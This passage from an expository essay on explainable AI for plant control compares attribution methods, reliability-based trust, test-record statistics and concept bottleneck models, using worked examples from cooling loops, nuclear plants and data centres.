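If we treat a missing reading as one at its baseline, this formula gives the same four scores as before, so the Shapley credits are still 0.40 and 0.20. Integrated gradients gives flow a credit of 0.30 + 0.20/3, or about 0.37, and temperature 0.10 + 0.40/3, or about 0.23. The credits differ because Shapley values depend only on the four end points, while integrated gradients depends on the slope along one path between them.

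Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, compared both methods on the Tennessee Eastman process, a benchmark chemical plant from 1993. They used a network that identifies faults from the plant's measurements and control settings, and averaged the credits over the first 100 samples after each fault began. The two methods highlighted the same variables for most of the 20 faults but diverged on four. The researchers judged agreement by inspecting a heatmap and gave no statistic for its degree.

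The table gives the normalised credits for two faults. In fault 11, the temperature of the cooling water entering the reactor varies. In fault 8, the composition of a feed stream varies.

| Variable | Fault 11, integrated gradients | Fault 11, SHAP | Fault 8, integrated gradients | Fault 8, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | 4.34 | 5.74 | −0.39 | 0.93 |
| Reactor cooling-water flow | 5.01 | 4.00 | 1.62 | 0.85 |
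| Reactor cooling-water outlet temperature | 2.11 | 0.65 | 6.37 | 1.60 |
| Compressor work | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.18 | 5.04 |
| Separator cooling-water outlet temperature | 0.23 | 0.35 | −0.24 | 2.28 |

For fault 11, both methods correctly pointed to the reactor's cooling system. For fault 8, they would have sent an operator to different equipment, and neither pointed to the feed. The network has no measurement of the feed's composition, so no attribution could have identified it directly. The closest inputs describe the composition of the mixture entering the reactor, and neither method gave any of them more than 0.43.

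Automation causes part of this difficulty. The plant's controllers counteract most disturbances by adjusting the reactor, so many faults show up in the same three reactor variables. An operator who sees those three highlighted knows to check the reactor, but may not be able to tell whether the cause is warm cooling water or a sticking cooling valve.

Gravanis and colleagues suggest that SHAP may be the more informative method for fault 8, because the variables it highlighted strayed further from normal operation. That is evidence about the plant, but it does not show which method better described the network. The network identified fault 8 with 99 percent accuracy, and it may have done so from the cooling water readings. An explanation's faithfulness is how well it matches what the model computed, which is different from how plausible an engineer finds it. One way to test faithfulness is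 to replace the highlighted readings and see whether the diagnosis changes, but the study did not do this.

Integrated gradients also gives identical credits for any two networks whose outputs are always the same, even if they compute those outputs in different ways internally. This limits its use for finding causes inside the model.

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found closer agreement between explanation methods. They trained a network in simulation to run three 30 kW air compressors at a tool factory. On a representative day of factory data, it used about 4 percent less energy than the installed controller. They compared SHAP with a simpler measure, the average slope of the output with respect to each input. Both methods ranked air pressure first in every set-up. In one set-up,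 the methods differed on the current load of one compressor. SHAP rated it 0.28 times as important as pressure, just above the next demand forecast, while the slope measure rated it only 0.08 times as important.

Bezold and colleagues also applied SHAP to a network that had barely begun training. This time, a compressor's load ranked as the most influential input, ahead of pressure. They conclude that attributions are informative only once a network performs reasonably well. But a faithful account of a bad controller ought to look odd, which could help an engineer reject it, whereas an attribution that made a bad controller look sensible would be dangerous.

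They also held pressure fixed at values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar, varied the forecast demand, and plotted the air flow the network requested. The plots show what the network would do in different situations, in units an operator knows. This is closer to the contrast Miller recommends than a ranking of inputs is, although it does not show why the network responds as it does.

### Regrouping credit by plant function

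A large plant has too many readings for an operator to interpret one by one. In *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI*, Shin, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on a nuclear plant simulator to recognise 15 abnormal events from 391 readings. They grouped the readings under 30 components and systems. To trace each diagnosis to the readings behind it, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output and divides the relevance at each layer among the values that contributed to it.

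The raw result was a heatmap with marks scattered across the plant. The software simplifies it using multilevel flow modelling, which describes a plant as flows of mass and energy and links each function to the goals it serves, much as the abstraction hierarchy does. For each diagnosis, the flow model traces the paths along which the fault could spread. The software takes the highest relevance score within each component, adds these scores along each path, and displays only the components on the path with the largest total.

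In a simulated leak from a steam generator tube, the raw scores highlighted the steam generator, a feedwater heater and the essential service water system. The final display kept the first two, added the pressuriser and dropped the service water system, which lay outside the physical path.

This display is easier to understand, but it may hide the evidence a supervisor most needs. The network gave weight to the service water. If that weight was unjustified, for instance because it came from an accident of the training data, the operator can no longer see the problem. Shin and colleagues removed the service water to avoid confusing operators, which makes sense when the display is used to diagnose the plant. An engineer checking the network should also see the raw scores.

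Shin and colleagues tested how faithful the raw scores were. They replaced up to ten of the most relevant readings with their normal values, one at a time, and recorded how much the network's performance fell. The area under the resulting curve was 9.38, where 10 would mean no loss. Two gradient-based methods did worse, at 9.60 and 9.96. Even the best list therefore accounted for only a small part of the network's success, which suggests that any short list leaves out much of what the network used. Shin and colleagues did not apply this test to the filtered display, and they say that usability tests are still to come.

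### Can an account produced afterwards be trusted?

Rudin's main objection applies to every method that explains an opaque model with a simpler stand-in. If the stand-in matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original, so the stand-in must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the network 90 percent of the time is wrong about the network in one case in ten, and the operator does not know which cases those are.

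Even if the stand-in's outputs always match the network's, it may use different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that this does not follow, because age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula that uses race can imitate software that does not. In a plant, a stand-in might similarly attribute a decision to outlet temperature when the network had used pump vibration, as long as the two usually rise together. An operator who relied on that explanation would check the thermometer instead of the vibration sensor.

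Defenders reply that an incomplete account can still be true. "Flow contributed 0.40" is a true statement about the network's scores in the worked example, even though it leaves out almost everything else. Rudin partly agrees, and suggests calling such results summaries of predictions instead of explanations. Lipton notes that explaining a network afterwards doesn't reduce its accuracy, and that people may explain their own decisions in the same way. Miller goes further and recommends building a separate, approximate model purely for explaining, even when the decisions come from a decision tree, because a model that makes good decisions may not explain them well.

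The strength of this reply depends on what the explanation is for. Sheh and Monteath accept a plausible account when a service robot has surprised someone, but they want introspective explanations for correcting faults, predicting how a critical system will behave and holding people accountable. In general, the only way to find where a stand-in differs from the original is to try more cases, and users may be unable to tell which type of explanation they are seeing. An attribution is therefore a reasonable hint about where to look first, but weak grounds for overriding a safety limit or clearing a network of blame after an accident. Whether explanations help operators catch errors is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment.

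Written reasons have the same problem and are more persuasive. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions in a game and a second model, trained on human players' explanations, put the strategy into words. The second model was rewarded for sounding like those players, so its explanations could be plausible without reflecting how the first model chose its actions. Even when a single language model writes both a recommendation for operators and the reasons for it, those reasons may not be what produced the recommendation. The closing assessment in Lee and colleagues' system, for example, never varies, so it cannot have given the reasons for any particular command. Where the reasons do vary, an engineer can change the reading they cite and see whether the recommendation changes too.

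### Making the network compute through its explanation

Lobet and Chiaromonte propose a network that has to use its explanation to reach its answer. They require the explanation to be part of the model, to come immediately before the output, and to refer only to inputs that people understand. Their design first computes a set of coefficients π from all the data x, then multiplies them by chosen, understandable quantities z and adds up the results:

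output = a + π₁(x) × z₁ + π₂(x) × z₂ + …

For the cooling loop, z₁ could be the shortfall in flow and z₂ the excess in inlet temperature. With illustrative values of 20 kg/s and 5 degrees, the network might compute

0.10 + 0.02 × 20 + 0.04 × 5 = 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.70

These are the same credits as in the Shapley example, but here they are steps in the calculation, so if one changes, the score must change too.

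The operator still cannot see why the coefficient for flow is 0.02, because the hidden part of the network now sets the coefficients. It could compute a score of 0.70 first and then output any coefficients that add up to it. Something similar happened in one of Lobet and Chiaromonte's tests, where networks had to detect triangles in simple images. One version classified the images accurately, but the pixels it marked as important matched the triangles barely better than chance. Versions with a better-designed final stage marked the triangles much more accurately. Showing the network the correct pixels for just 25 training images improved its explanations further. These tests used only images, where anyone can see whether a mark falls on a triangle. Engineers would have to check a coefficient for coolant flow against plant physics or known faults.

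Alishiri and Arzani (2026), in *Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data*, make the whole calculation readable for problems in fluid flow. They replace the neural network with a sum of integrals chosen from a fixed library, so the output is exactly the sum of the contributions from different regions of the input. In tests on blood flow and unsteady aerodynamics, the most influential regions were usually those where the flow changed sharply, which makes physical sense. To keep the sum exact, they removed a nonlinear step from their earlier model, which somewhat reduced the range of patterns it could represent. Rudin's argument that interpretability need not reduce accuracy is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, and flow fields are a harder test of it.

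## The case that tested reliability is enough

People can measure how often a network is right without knowing how it reaches its answers. Some philosophers argue that high enough measured accuracy, under the right conditions, justifies trust on its own. The best-known version of this argument comes from medicine, where doctors have long relied on treatments whose workings they cannot explain.

The philosopher Alex John London (2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors can justify prescribing these drugs because there is evidence that they help. The best evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers use chance to decide who gets the treatment.

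Plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler puts patients at risk, and that a blanket preference for simple models is "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for that risk.

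London also responds to the example of the pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk. In London's view, the mistake would be to use the model for a task on which nobody had tested it, so London would restrict each model to tasks on which it has passed tests, including trials against current practice. That rule would also stop a plant from leaving decisions to the network that learned to treat heavy pump vibration as safe, because nobody had tested that network without operators intervening. But someone has to notice that the task has changed, and examining what the network has learned is one way to do that.

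The argument is weaker for power plants than for medicine. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where engineers understand the causes well enough to calculate what a bridge will bear and to explain their decisions. London's objection to putting explanations ahead of accuracy applies only to fields that lack such knowledge. A cooling loop whose heat balance can be written in one line is more like a bridge. The argument is stronger for predictions that engineers cannot derive reliably from theory, such as when a worn bearing will fail.

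### The charge of a double standard

Human experts often cannot state their reasons either. According to London, doctors' judgement draws on associations that are often inaccessible to anyone else. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) cites Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that medical AI need not be more transparent than human decision-makers and that nobody can effectively inspect human decisions. An experienced operator who distrusts a pump because it sounds wrong may be unable to say more than that, but colleagues may still be right to take the warning seriously.

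This is a fair charge against anyone who demands a full account from a network but accepts "experience" from a person, but it does not show that both deserve the same trust on the same evidence. Operators can answer follow-up questions, even if imperfectly. They also make different mistakes from one another, so one may catch another's error. Two copies of a network make the same mistake when given the same readings, so a utility that installs the network at ten plants will have the same faults at all ten. Applying one standard to both may mean testing the network harder than any individual operator.

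### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot say how the process works. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this view to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma extended it to medical AI. Their example is a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the system reliably gives trustworthy results, medical staff are justified in believing that its dose is right.

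Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot justify trust in an opaque algorithm. A tool that explains the algorithm is itself an algorithm, so its users need some reason to believe the explanation, and a convincing heatmap does not give them one. This is a strong argument against the approximate stand-ins that Rudin criticises, but it has little force against a short formula that a person can check by hand.

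They take four indicators of reliability from Durán and Formanek:

- **Verification and validation:** developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis:** researchers check whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of its simplifications.
- **History of implementations:** developers favour methods that have worked before and avoid those that have failed.
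- **Expert knowledge:** specialists assess the system and its results.

A high test score is only part of this evidence. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) discusses a network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to separate criminals from non-criminals using ID photographs. It was about 95 percent accurate. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggests that the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán still argues that these results did not justify calling anyone a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances that cannot be seen in a face.

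Durán therefore requires a reliable system to fit established knowledge of its subject. This makes the position more defensible but also brings it closer to its opponents' view, because somebody has to understand the subject and what the system is supposed to represent. Durán and Jongsma call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) note in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that this seems to conflict with Durán and Jongsma's main claim that reliabilism does not need transparency.

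Durán and Jongsma do not think a justified belief settles what to do. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. Two doctors accept the prediction, but one gives antibiotics immediately and the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Choosing which districts lose power in a grid emergency is a similar decision.

### Whether trust requires an explanation

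*Against Interpretability* (Krishnan, 2020) challenges the widespread belief that machine learning has a "black box problem". According to Pedeferri's summary (2021), Krishnan argues that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as fairness or reliability, and may be able to reach those goals in other ways. Krishnan also distinguishes the causes of an output from its justification. If someone is asked to defend an answer and describes their neurons firing, they have given a cause but no reason to believe the answer. A trace through a neural network may be equally unhelpful. Krishnan does not go as far as saying that researchers should abandon the concept of interpretability.

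A test record serves some of these goals better than others, because it can establish how often the network's advice works but not why it failed in a particular case.

Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that although some kinds of trust plausibly require explainability, the kinds appropriate for AI do not. In an interview on the radio programme Philosopher's Zone (*AI, reliability and trust*, 2025), Baron gives the example of trusting a friend to look after a cat, which may include expecting the friend to feel a moral obligation. It isn't clear that an AI can feel one. *Data over dialogue* (2025) similarly notes that on many philosophical accounts, trust between people requires the right motives as well as reliability, and that AI has no goodwill towards anyone.

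Baron thinks a record of results can be enough for reliance. Suppose someone finds an alien device in a field and learns through long use that it gives excellent recipes. It would be reasonable to rely on the device even if it were impossible in principle to explain. Baron accepts that an explanation would make reliance easier, but denies that it is strictly necessary. Fan objects that an opaque system is not a proper object of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, replies that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

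The recipe device is an easy case because its owner can try it every day and a failure only spoils a meal. Advice for a reactor emergency is rarely needed, and a failure may have very serious consequences. Baron's argument shows that a track record could justify reliance without an explanation, but whether a particular plant can obtain such a record is a statistical question.

### What the test record must contain

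A reliability record has to include the conditions it covers. In *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) argue that large models are now too complex for physicists to guarantee their behaviour by design, so researchers have to test them after training to establish the range in which they are safe to use. For a plant, that range might cover power levels, start-up and shutdown, and the instruments that must be working. Reliability can also vary by location. Durán cites Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer-treatment adviser, which had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' best diagnoses.

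The record also needs enough cases. Suppose a network fails in a fraction p of cases, and engineers run n independent trials. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the upper bound is about 1 in 1,000. A bound of 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. One failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

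Such numbers are very hard to reach for rare emergencies. If an emergency happened at each reactor once every ten years, the 94 US reactors would have about nine a year between them, so collecting 3,000 cases would take about 320 years and collecting 3 million would take about 320,000. Trials from ordinary operation cannot replace emergency trials. If only 10 of 3,000 successful trials were emergencies, the bound on the failure rate for the whole set would still be 1 in 1,000, but the bound for emergencies alone would be about 26 percent.

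The trials must also be independent. Three thousand readings taken once a second during one 50-minute emergency are closer to one trial than to 3,000. Engineers can simulate millions of emergencies, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to the simulator. If the simulator misrepresents one real emergency in a hundred, a simulated failure rate of 1 in a million is weak evidence of how the network will perform in the plant. Grosso and colleagues warn that errors in a simulation can carry through an entire analysis, and physicists put great effort into modelling how their simulations might be wrong.

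A plant may not need such a low failure rate from the network alone. If the emergency happens once in 100 years at a plant and the network fails in 1 emergency in 1,000, such a failure would happen on average once in 100,000 years. Independent protection, such as an automatic shutdown, would reduce the risk of harm further. It is therefore more realistic to rely on testing alone when the network's advice is backed by such protection than when the network is the last defence.

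Finally, engineers have to keep checking the network after they install it. Aspirin works the same way from year to year, but a network can become less accurate when circumstances change. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that correctly diagnoses more severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the algorithm still adjusts for it and diagnoses cancers as more serious than they are.

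Detecting such drift takes time. If the error rate doubles from 1 to 2 percent, engineers need about 800 cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. At ten recommendations a day, that takes about 80 days. They also need to know which recommendations were wrong. Véliz and colleagues point out that unnecessary surgery is hard to recognise afterwards, and that only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment. An unnecessary power cut is also hard to recognise, because the plant stays safe and the advice looks successful.

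### An average and the case at hand

Even an excellent record doesn't show the operator whether the recommendation on the screen is one of the failures. Suppose a network is right in 99 percent of 10,000 cases. Of these, 9,900 come from steady running and 100 from start-up, with 50 errors in each group, so the network is wrong in half of the start-up cases.

Separate records for steady running and start-up would expose this weakness, but they would not show which half of the start-up recommendations to reject. Engineers could divide the record further, by season or pump age, but each division leaves fewer cases and a looser bound on the failure rate. An average may be enough for a manager deciding whether to buy the network, but the operator has to judge one recommendation at a time. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* identifies a similar problem in medicine, where opacity matters partly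 because it can make it harder for doctors and machines to make good decisions together.

Defenders of tested reliability can reply that the network should also report how uncertain it is. Its confidence is calibrated if, for example, it is right in about 90 percent of the cases where it reports 90 percent confidence. Its confidence also has to be lower in the cases where it is more likely to be wrong. Otherwise, the network in the example could report 99 percent confidence every time and be perfectly calibrated over the 10,000 cases without helping the operator.

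Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin with a guarantee. Suppose engineers compare a network's predicted outlet temperatures with measurements in 999 cases it did not train on. They rank the errors by size, and the 950th smallest is 1.8 degrees. A new prediction of 316 °C then becomes a range from 314.2 to 317.8 °C. Ranges made this way contain the true value at least 95 percent of the time, provided the new case comes from the same conditions as the 999. The guarantee is an average over all cases, so the misses could all occur during start-up.

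Out-of-range detection looks for inputs unlike those in the test record, so that the network can withhold its advice and leave the decision to the operator. It has to compare readings with one another, as an ecological display does. In the cooling loop at constant power, a low flow normally comes with a high outlet temperature. Suppose the two have a correlation of −0.95, and let z₁ and z₂ be their distances from average, in standard deviations. The Mahalanobis distance, a common measure of how unusual a combination is, is

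d = √[(z₁² + 1.9 z₁z₂ + z₂²) ÷ 0.0975]

If flow is 2 standard deviations low and temperature is 1.9 high, d is 2.0, which is unremarkable. If flow is just as low but temperature is average, d is 6.4. The second combination might mean that the flow meter has stuck.

Neither method helps much when the plant changes but its readings do not. The patients near the closed factory still have the same postcode and similar scans, so a detector that uses only the inputs will not flag them as unusual. Similarly, engineers might install a pump that runs smoothly until it breaks, where the old model vibrated before failing. The vibration readings would stay in the familiar range, and the network's confidence would be as high as before. The first warning may be a failure, unless someone who knows about the new pump asks whether the old test record still applies.

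## The case for physical quantities in place of explanations

A test record shows how often a network has been right, but an operator has to judge the current recommendation. Physically grounded outputs, such as a predicted temperature, its margin to the limit and the expected effect of the recommended action, let the operator do this without knowing how the network works. If the prediction is wrong, the plant's instruments will show it.

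*Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in radio communications, distinguishes trustworthiness from explainability and warns that an explainable but unreliable model can inspire misplaced confidence. People who would replace explanations with physical quantities go further, because they think being able to check an output removes most of the need to know where it came from.

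### What the operator learns from a forecast

Suppose the outlet of the cooling loop is at 320 °C again, but this time it is rising by 0.5 °C a minute. The limit is 330 °C, so

time to limit = (330 − 320) °C ÷ 0.5 °C per minute = 20 minutes

The display shows this figure and a forecast that cutting power from 50 to 45 MW will bring the outlet to 316 °C. The operator knows what is going wrong, how soon it will matter and what the cut should achieve. The operator can also check the forecast against the heat balance, which gives 316 °C at 45 MW, and against the thermometer, which should read about 322 °C in four minutes if nobody acts.

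The display does not show why the network expects the temperature to keep rising. It also does not show when the forecasts are likely to fail, which only a test record for the relevant conditions can establish. The reason for the rise matters even to someone who already has the forecast, because it changes the numbers. The outlet could be warming because the incoming water is getting warmer or because the flow is falling. The table shows how long the operator would have in each case if the cut came immediately and the loop responded without delay.

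| Cause of the rise | Time to limit at 50 MW | Time to limit at 45 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Inlet temperature rising by 0.5 °C a minute | 20 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Flow falling by 3.1 kg/s a minute | 16 minutes | 23 minutes |

Falling flow leaves less time because the temperature rise across the loop is inversely proportional to flow, so the outlet warms faster and faster. In both cases the cut only delays the warming, and the outlet stays at 316 °C only if the cause stops. A good network might allow for all this, but an operator who sees only "20 minutes" and "316 °C" cannot tell whether it has.

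### Margins and time to a limit

The simplest design shows a predicted quantity beside its limit, with the time left before it reaches that limit. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, designed a control-room screen that does this. One panel shows the time left before the reactor trips (shuts down automatically), and the panel's colour indicates the level of risk. Selecting the panel brings up the variables that could cause the trip, with the margin for each. Cho and Lee included the time because operators who misjudge it may respond too late.

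Cho and Lee, however, present these numbers alongside reasons rather than in place of them. The same screen shows several possible diagnoses with the network's confidence in each, the plant systems that contributed most to the diagnosis, and any instrument that appears faulty. They have not yet tested the screen with operators.

Najar and Wang (2024), in *Enhancing Nuclear Power Plant Safety and Reliability*, also thought a physical output was not enough. They trained a network on simulated loss-of-coolant accidents. It used ten plant readings to predict the peak temperature of the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel, with an average error of about 8 °C. The output was already in degrees, but they wrote that the network's hidden workings led to a lack of trust, and they added SHAP rankings of its inputs. They did not ask any operators, so the study is evidence only of what two researchers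 thought operators would need.

A margin also needs an error range. If the cooling loop's outlet is warming by somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6 °C a minute, it will reach the limit in 17 to 25 minutes. If reducing power takes five minutes to have an effect, a careful operator should plan on having 12 minutes to decide.

### Estimates of what no instrument measures

A virtual sensor estimates an important quantity that no instrument measures, using readings taken elsewhere. *Virtual Sensing-Enabled Digital Twin Framework for Real-Time Monitoring of Nuclear Systems* (2024) proposes neural networks as virtual sensors for parts of a reactor that are too harsh or too hard to reach for ordinary sensors. In the cooling loop, a virtual sensor might estimate the hottest point on the inside of a pipe.

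The operator cannot check this estimate against a thermometer, because the virtual sensor is used where there isn't one. Engineers therefore have to test the virtual sensor in advance and keep testing it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has detailed rules for a similar case. With approval, a plant's owner can report emissions that a model predicts from process readings, instead of measuring them continuously in the chimney. EPA's *Performance Specification 16* (2017) covers any model, algorithm or equation used in this way.

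Before using the predictions to show continual compliance with a limit, the owner must compare them with reference measurements in at least 27 runs, nine each at low, medium and high load. The owner must then check the input sensors daily and test the predictions against a portable analyser or reference method every quarter, with a fuller test in one quarter of each year. In an ordinary quarterly test, if the analyser averages 50 parts per million over three runs, the predictions must average between 45 and 55. Predictions do not count if an input was outside its approved range. The owner must certify the model again after changes that could significantly affect emissions, such as turbine ageing.

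The owner of a model fitted to data must make the training data available but does not have to explain individual predictions. This is a useful precedent for replacing explanations with checked quantities. The approach works because a technician can check the predictions with an analyser in the chimney. Nobody can take such measurements every quarter in the middle of a reactor core, so engineers there would have to rely more on simulations and experiments in test facilities.

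### Forecasts for each possible action

A network can also predict what would happen under each of several actions and leave the choice to a separate rule. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a system that cools Google's data centres in this way. Every five minutes it takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict the energy use and temperature that would follow from each candidate action. If E(a) is the predicted energy use for action a and T(a) the predicted temperature, the system in essence solves

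choose a to minimise E(a), subject to T(a) ≤ T_max

The real system also discards actions in which it has low confidence, and a local controller checks the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators can switch back to conventional control at any time. Cooling energy savings grew from 12 percent to about 30 percent over nine months. An earlier version only recommended actions, but operators found that carrying them out took too much effort.

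This design makes the reason for the choice explicit. Suppose the cooling-loop network predicts 316 °C at 45 MW and 312 °C at 40 MW, and the rule is to make the smallest cut that leaves a margin of at least ten degrees. An operator can see why the system recommends 45 MW. The network's workings remain hidden, but they affect the decision only through the predicted temperatures.

The forecasts are harder to check than they look because the operator only finds out what happens under the chosen action, so an unnecessary power cut is hard to recognise afterwards. An action can also look best only because the network's forecast for it is too optimistic, and the more actions the system compares, the more likely it is to find such an error. The network's average accuracy therefore overstates its accuracy for the actions it recommends.

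"What if" forecasts also require the network to separate causes from correlations. Operators tend to cut power when the outlet is hot, so a network trained on their records might predict that cutting power will raise the temperature. An operator would reject that forecast immediately, but a similar mistake would be harder to spot in a system without a simple heat balance. D'Elia, Termine and Flammini (2025), in *Towards explainable decision support using hybrid neural models for logistic terminal automation*, raise this concern about freight terminals, where planners might ask whether more cranes at peak times would reduce train delays. They propose learning the causal links between named variables first, but they have not yet tested the idea.

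A neural network can speed up electricity grid simulations without supplying the final answer. Grid operators run these simulations every 5 to 30 minutes to check how a component failure would affect voltages and line flows. *Contingency Analysis with Warm Starter using Probabilistic Graphical Model* (Li, Pandey and Pileggi, 2023) trained a model to predict the voltages after a cyberattack that changes demand in many places at once. A physics-based solver then used the prediction as its starting point, which made the simulations about five times faster on a realistic grid model with 2,000 connection points. A poor prediction may slow the solver down or prevent it from finding an answer, but any voltages that reach the operator come from the solver.

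### Decisions computed from named quantities

In a concept bottleneck model, the network first predicts a set of named quantities, or concepts, and then computes its decision only from them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as

ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ), so ŷ = f(g(x))

Here x is the raw input, ĉ is the list of predicted concepts and ŷ is the final output. For the cooling loop, g might estimate flow, inlet temperature and power from hundreds of signals, and f might use the heat balance to decide whether to recommend a power reduction. If g estimates the flow at 200 kg/s, the calculated outlet temperature is 330 °C and the system recommends a reduction. An operator who sees two flow meters reading 250 kg/s can replace the estimate with that value. The calculated temperature then falls to 320 °C, and the system no longer recommends a reduction.

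Koh and colleagues trained such models in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, it learns from the values that g predicts. Joint training adjusts both parts together to minimise

error in the output + λ × error in the concepts

where a larger λ gives more weight to the concepts. On knee X-rays, the jointly trained model graded arthritis slightly better than an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.42 grades against 0.44. On photographs of 200 bird species it did slightly worse, with 20 percent of birds misidentified against 17.5 percent.

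*Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Forest, Rombach and Fink, 2024) applied the method to simulated jet engines. Its models predicted which components were degrading and used those predictions to estimate how many flights remained before failure. An engineer can inspect a turbine that the model has flagged, confirm the damage and get a new estimate. The strictest version, which allowed only a yes or no for each component, had a typical error of 12.5 flights, against 6.8 for an ordinary network. A version that represented each component with a list of 16 numbers reduced the error to 6.2, but those numbers could carry information beyond whether the component was degrading. The models were less reliable when two turbines degraded together, and usually flagged only the worse one.

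Some researchers want to extend this idea to networks that predict how a whole system will change over time. Peper (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, argues that training such networks with physical knowledge is not enough, and that their internal values should correspond to physical quantities. *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (2024) argues that those values should also change over time in physically valid ways. Measuring the quantities exactly for every training image is expensive, so the paper's method trains the network with approximate information about them instead.

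### Hidden information in the named quantities

A concept bottleneck can look transparent while its named quantities carry extra information, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the true flow is 250 kg/s. During joint training, the first part of the network might learn to output 249.8 when a pump bearing is healthy and 250.2 when it is worn, and the second part might learn to use the difference. The display rounds both to 250, so the operator sees the same flow with two different recommendations. If the operator types in 250.0, this erases the hidden signal and the results are unpredictable.

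*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best that anyone could achieve from the true concepts:

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

If perfect knowledge of the named quantities allows 90 percent accuracy and the model reaches 96 percent, the other 6 points must come from something else. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines leakage into the prediction, for a single concept, as occurring when I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the network's representation of it and Y is the correct answer. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

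*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective, which rewards each internal value for containing its concept but does not penalise it for containing other information. Its method adds a penalty for any difference between the internal value and a target computed from the true concept alone. For a continuous quantity such as flow, the target is a fixed multiple of the true value. The method also adds random noise, which makes small hidden differences harder to read.

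Other researchers round each concept's value to yes or no, which leaves less room for hidden information but discards detail. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes the opposite approach, which gives the network extra unnamed values so that it is less likely to encode hidden information in the named ones, but part of the decision then depends on values that nobody can interpret.

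Measurements of leakage can mislead too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found almost no leakage in an energy-based model, which scores how well concepts and answers fit together. Its leakage score was 0.0017, against 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, but only because it predicted the answer from the image without using its concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) introduces a design that accounts for relationships between concepts, and tests it for leakage in two ways. The first test retrains the model with shuffled concept labels, which should make accurate answers impossible unless information is leaking. The second replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should not make the answers worse. The new model showed no sign of leakage, while an older design with continuous concept values leaked strongly.

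Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth keeping because the named concepts are rarely complete. With only 22 bird attributes, a model with very little leakage identified 48 percent of birds correctly, while a model with 500 additional unnamed values identified 73 percent. Espinosa Zarlenga trained the larger model with an added penalty for wrong answers when all the named concepts were correct, and it still responded properly when someone corrected a concept.

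This compromise makes more sense for predicting when a bearing will fail than for the cooling loop. Engineers cannot list everything that affects a bearing, but three quantities and a known heat capacity determine the loop's outlet temperature in steady conditions. Engineers can also use the heat balance as the second stage, which leaves little room for leakage because a fixed formula cannot learn to use information hidden in its inputs.

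### Does this only move the black box?

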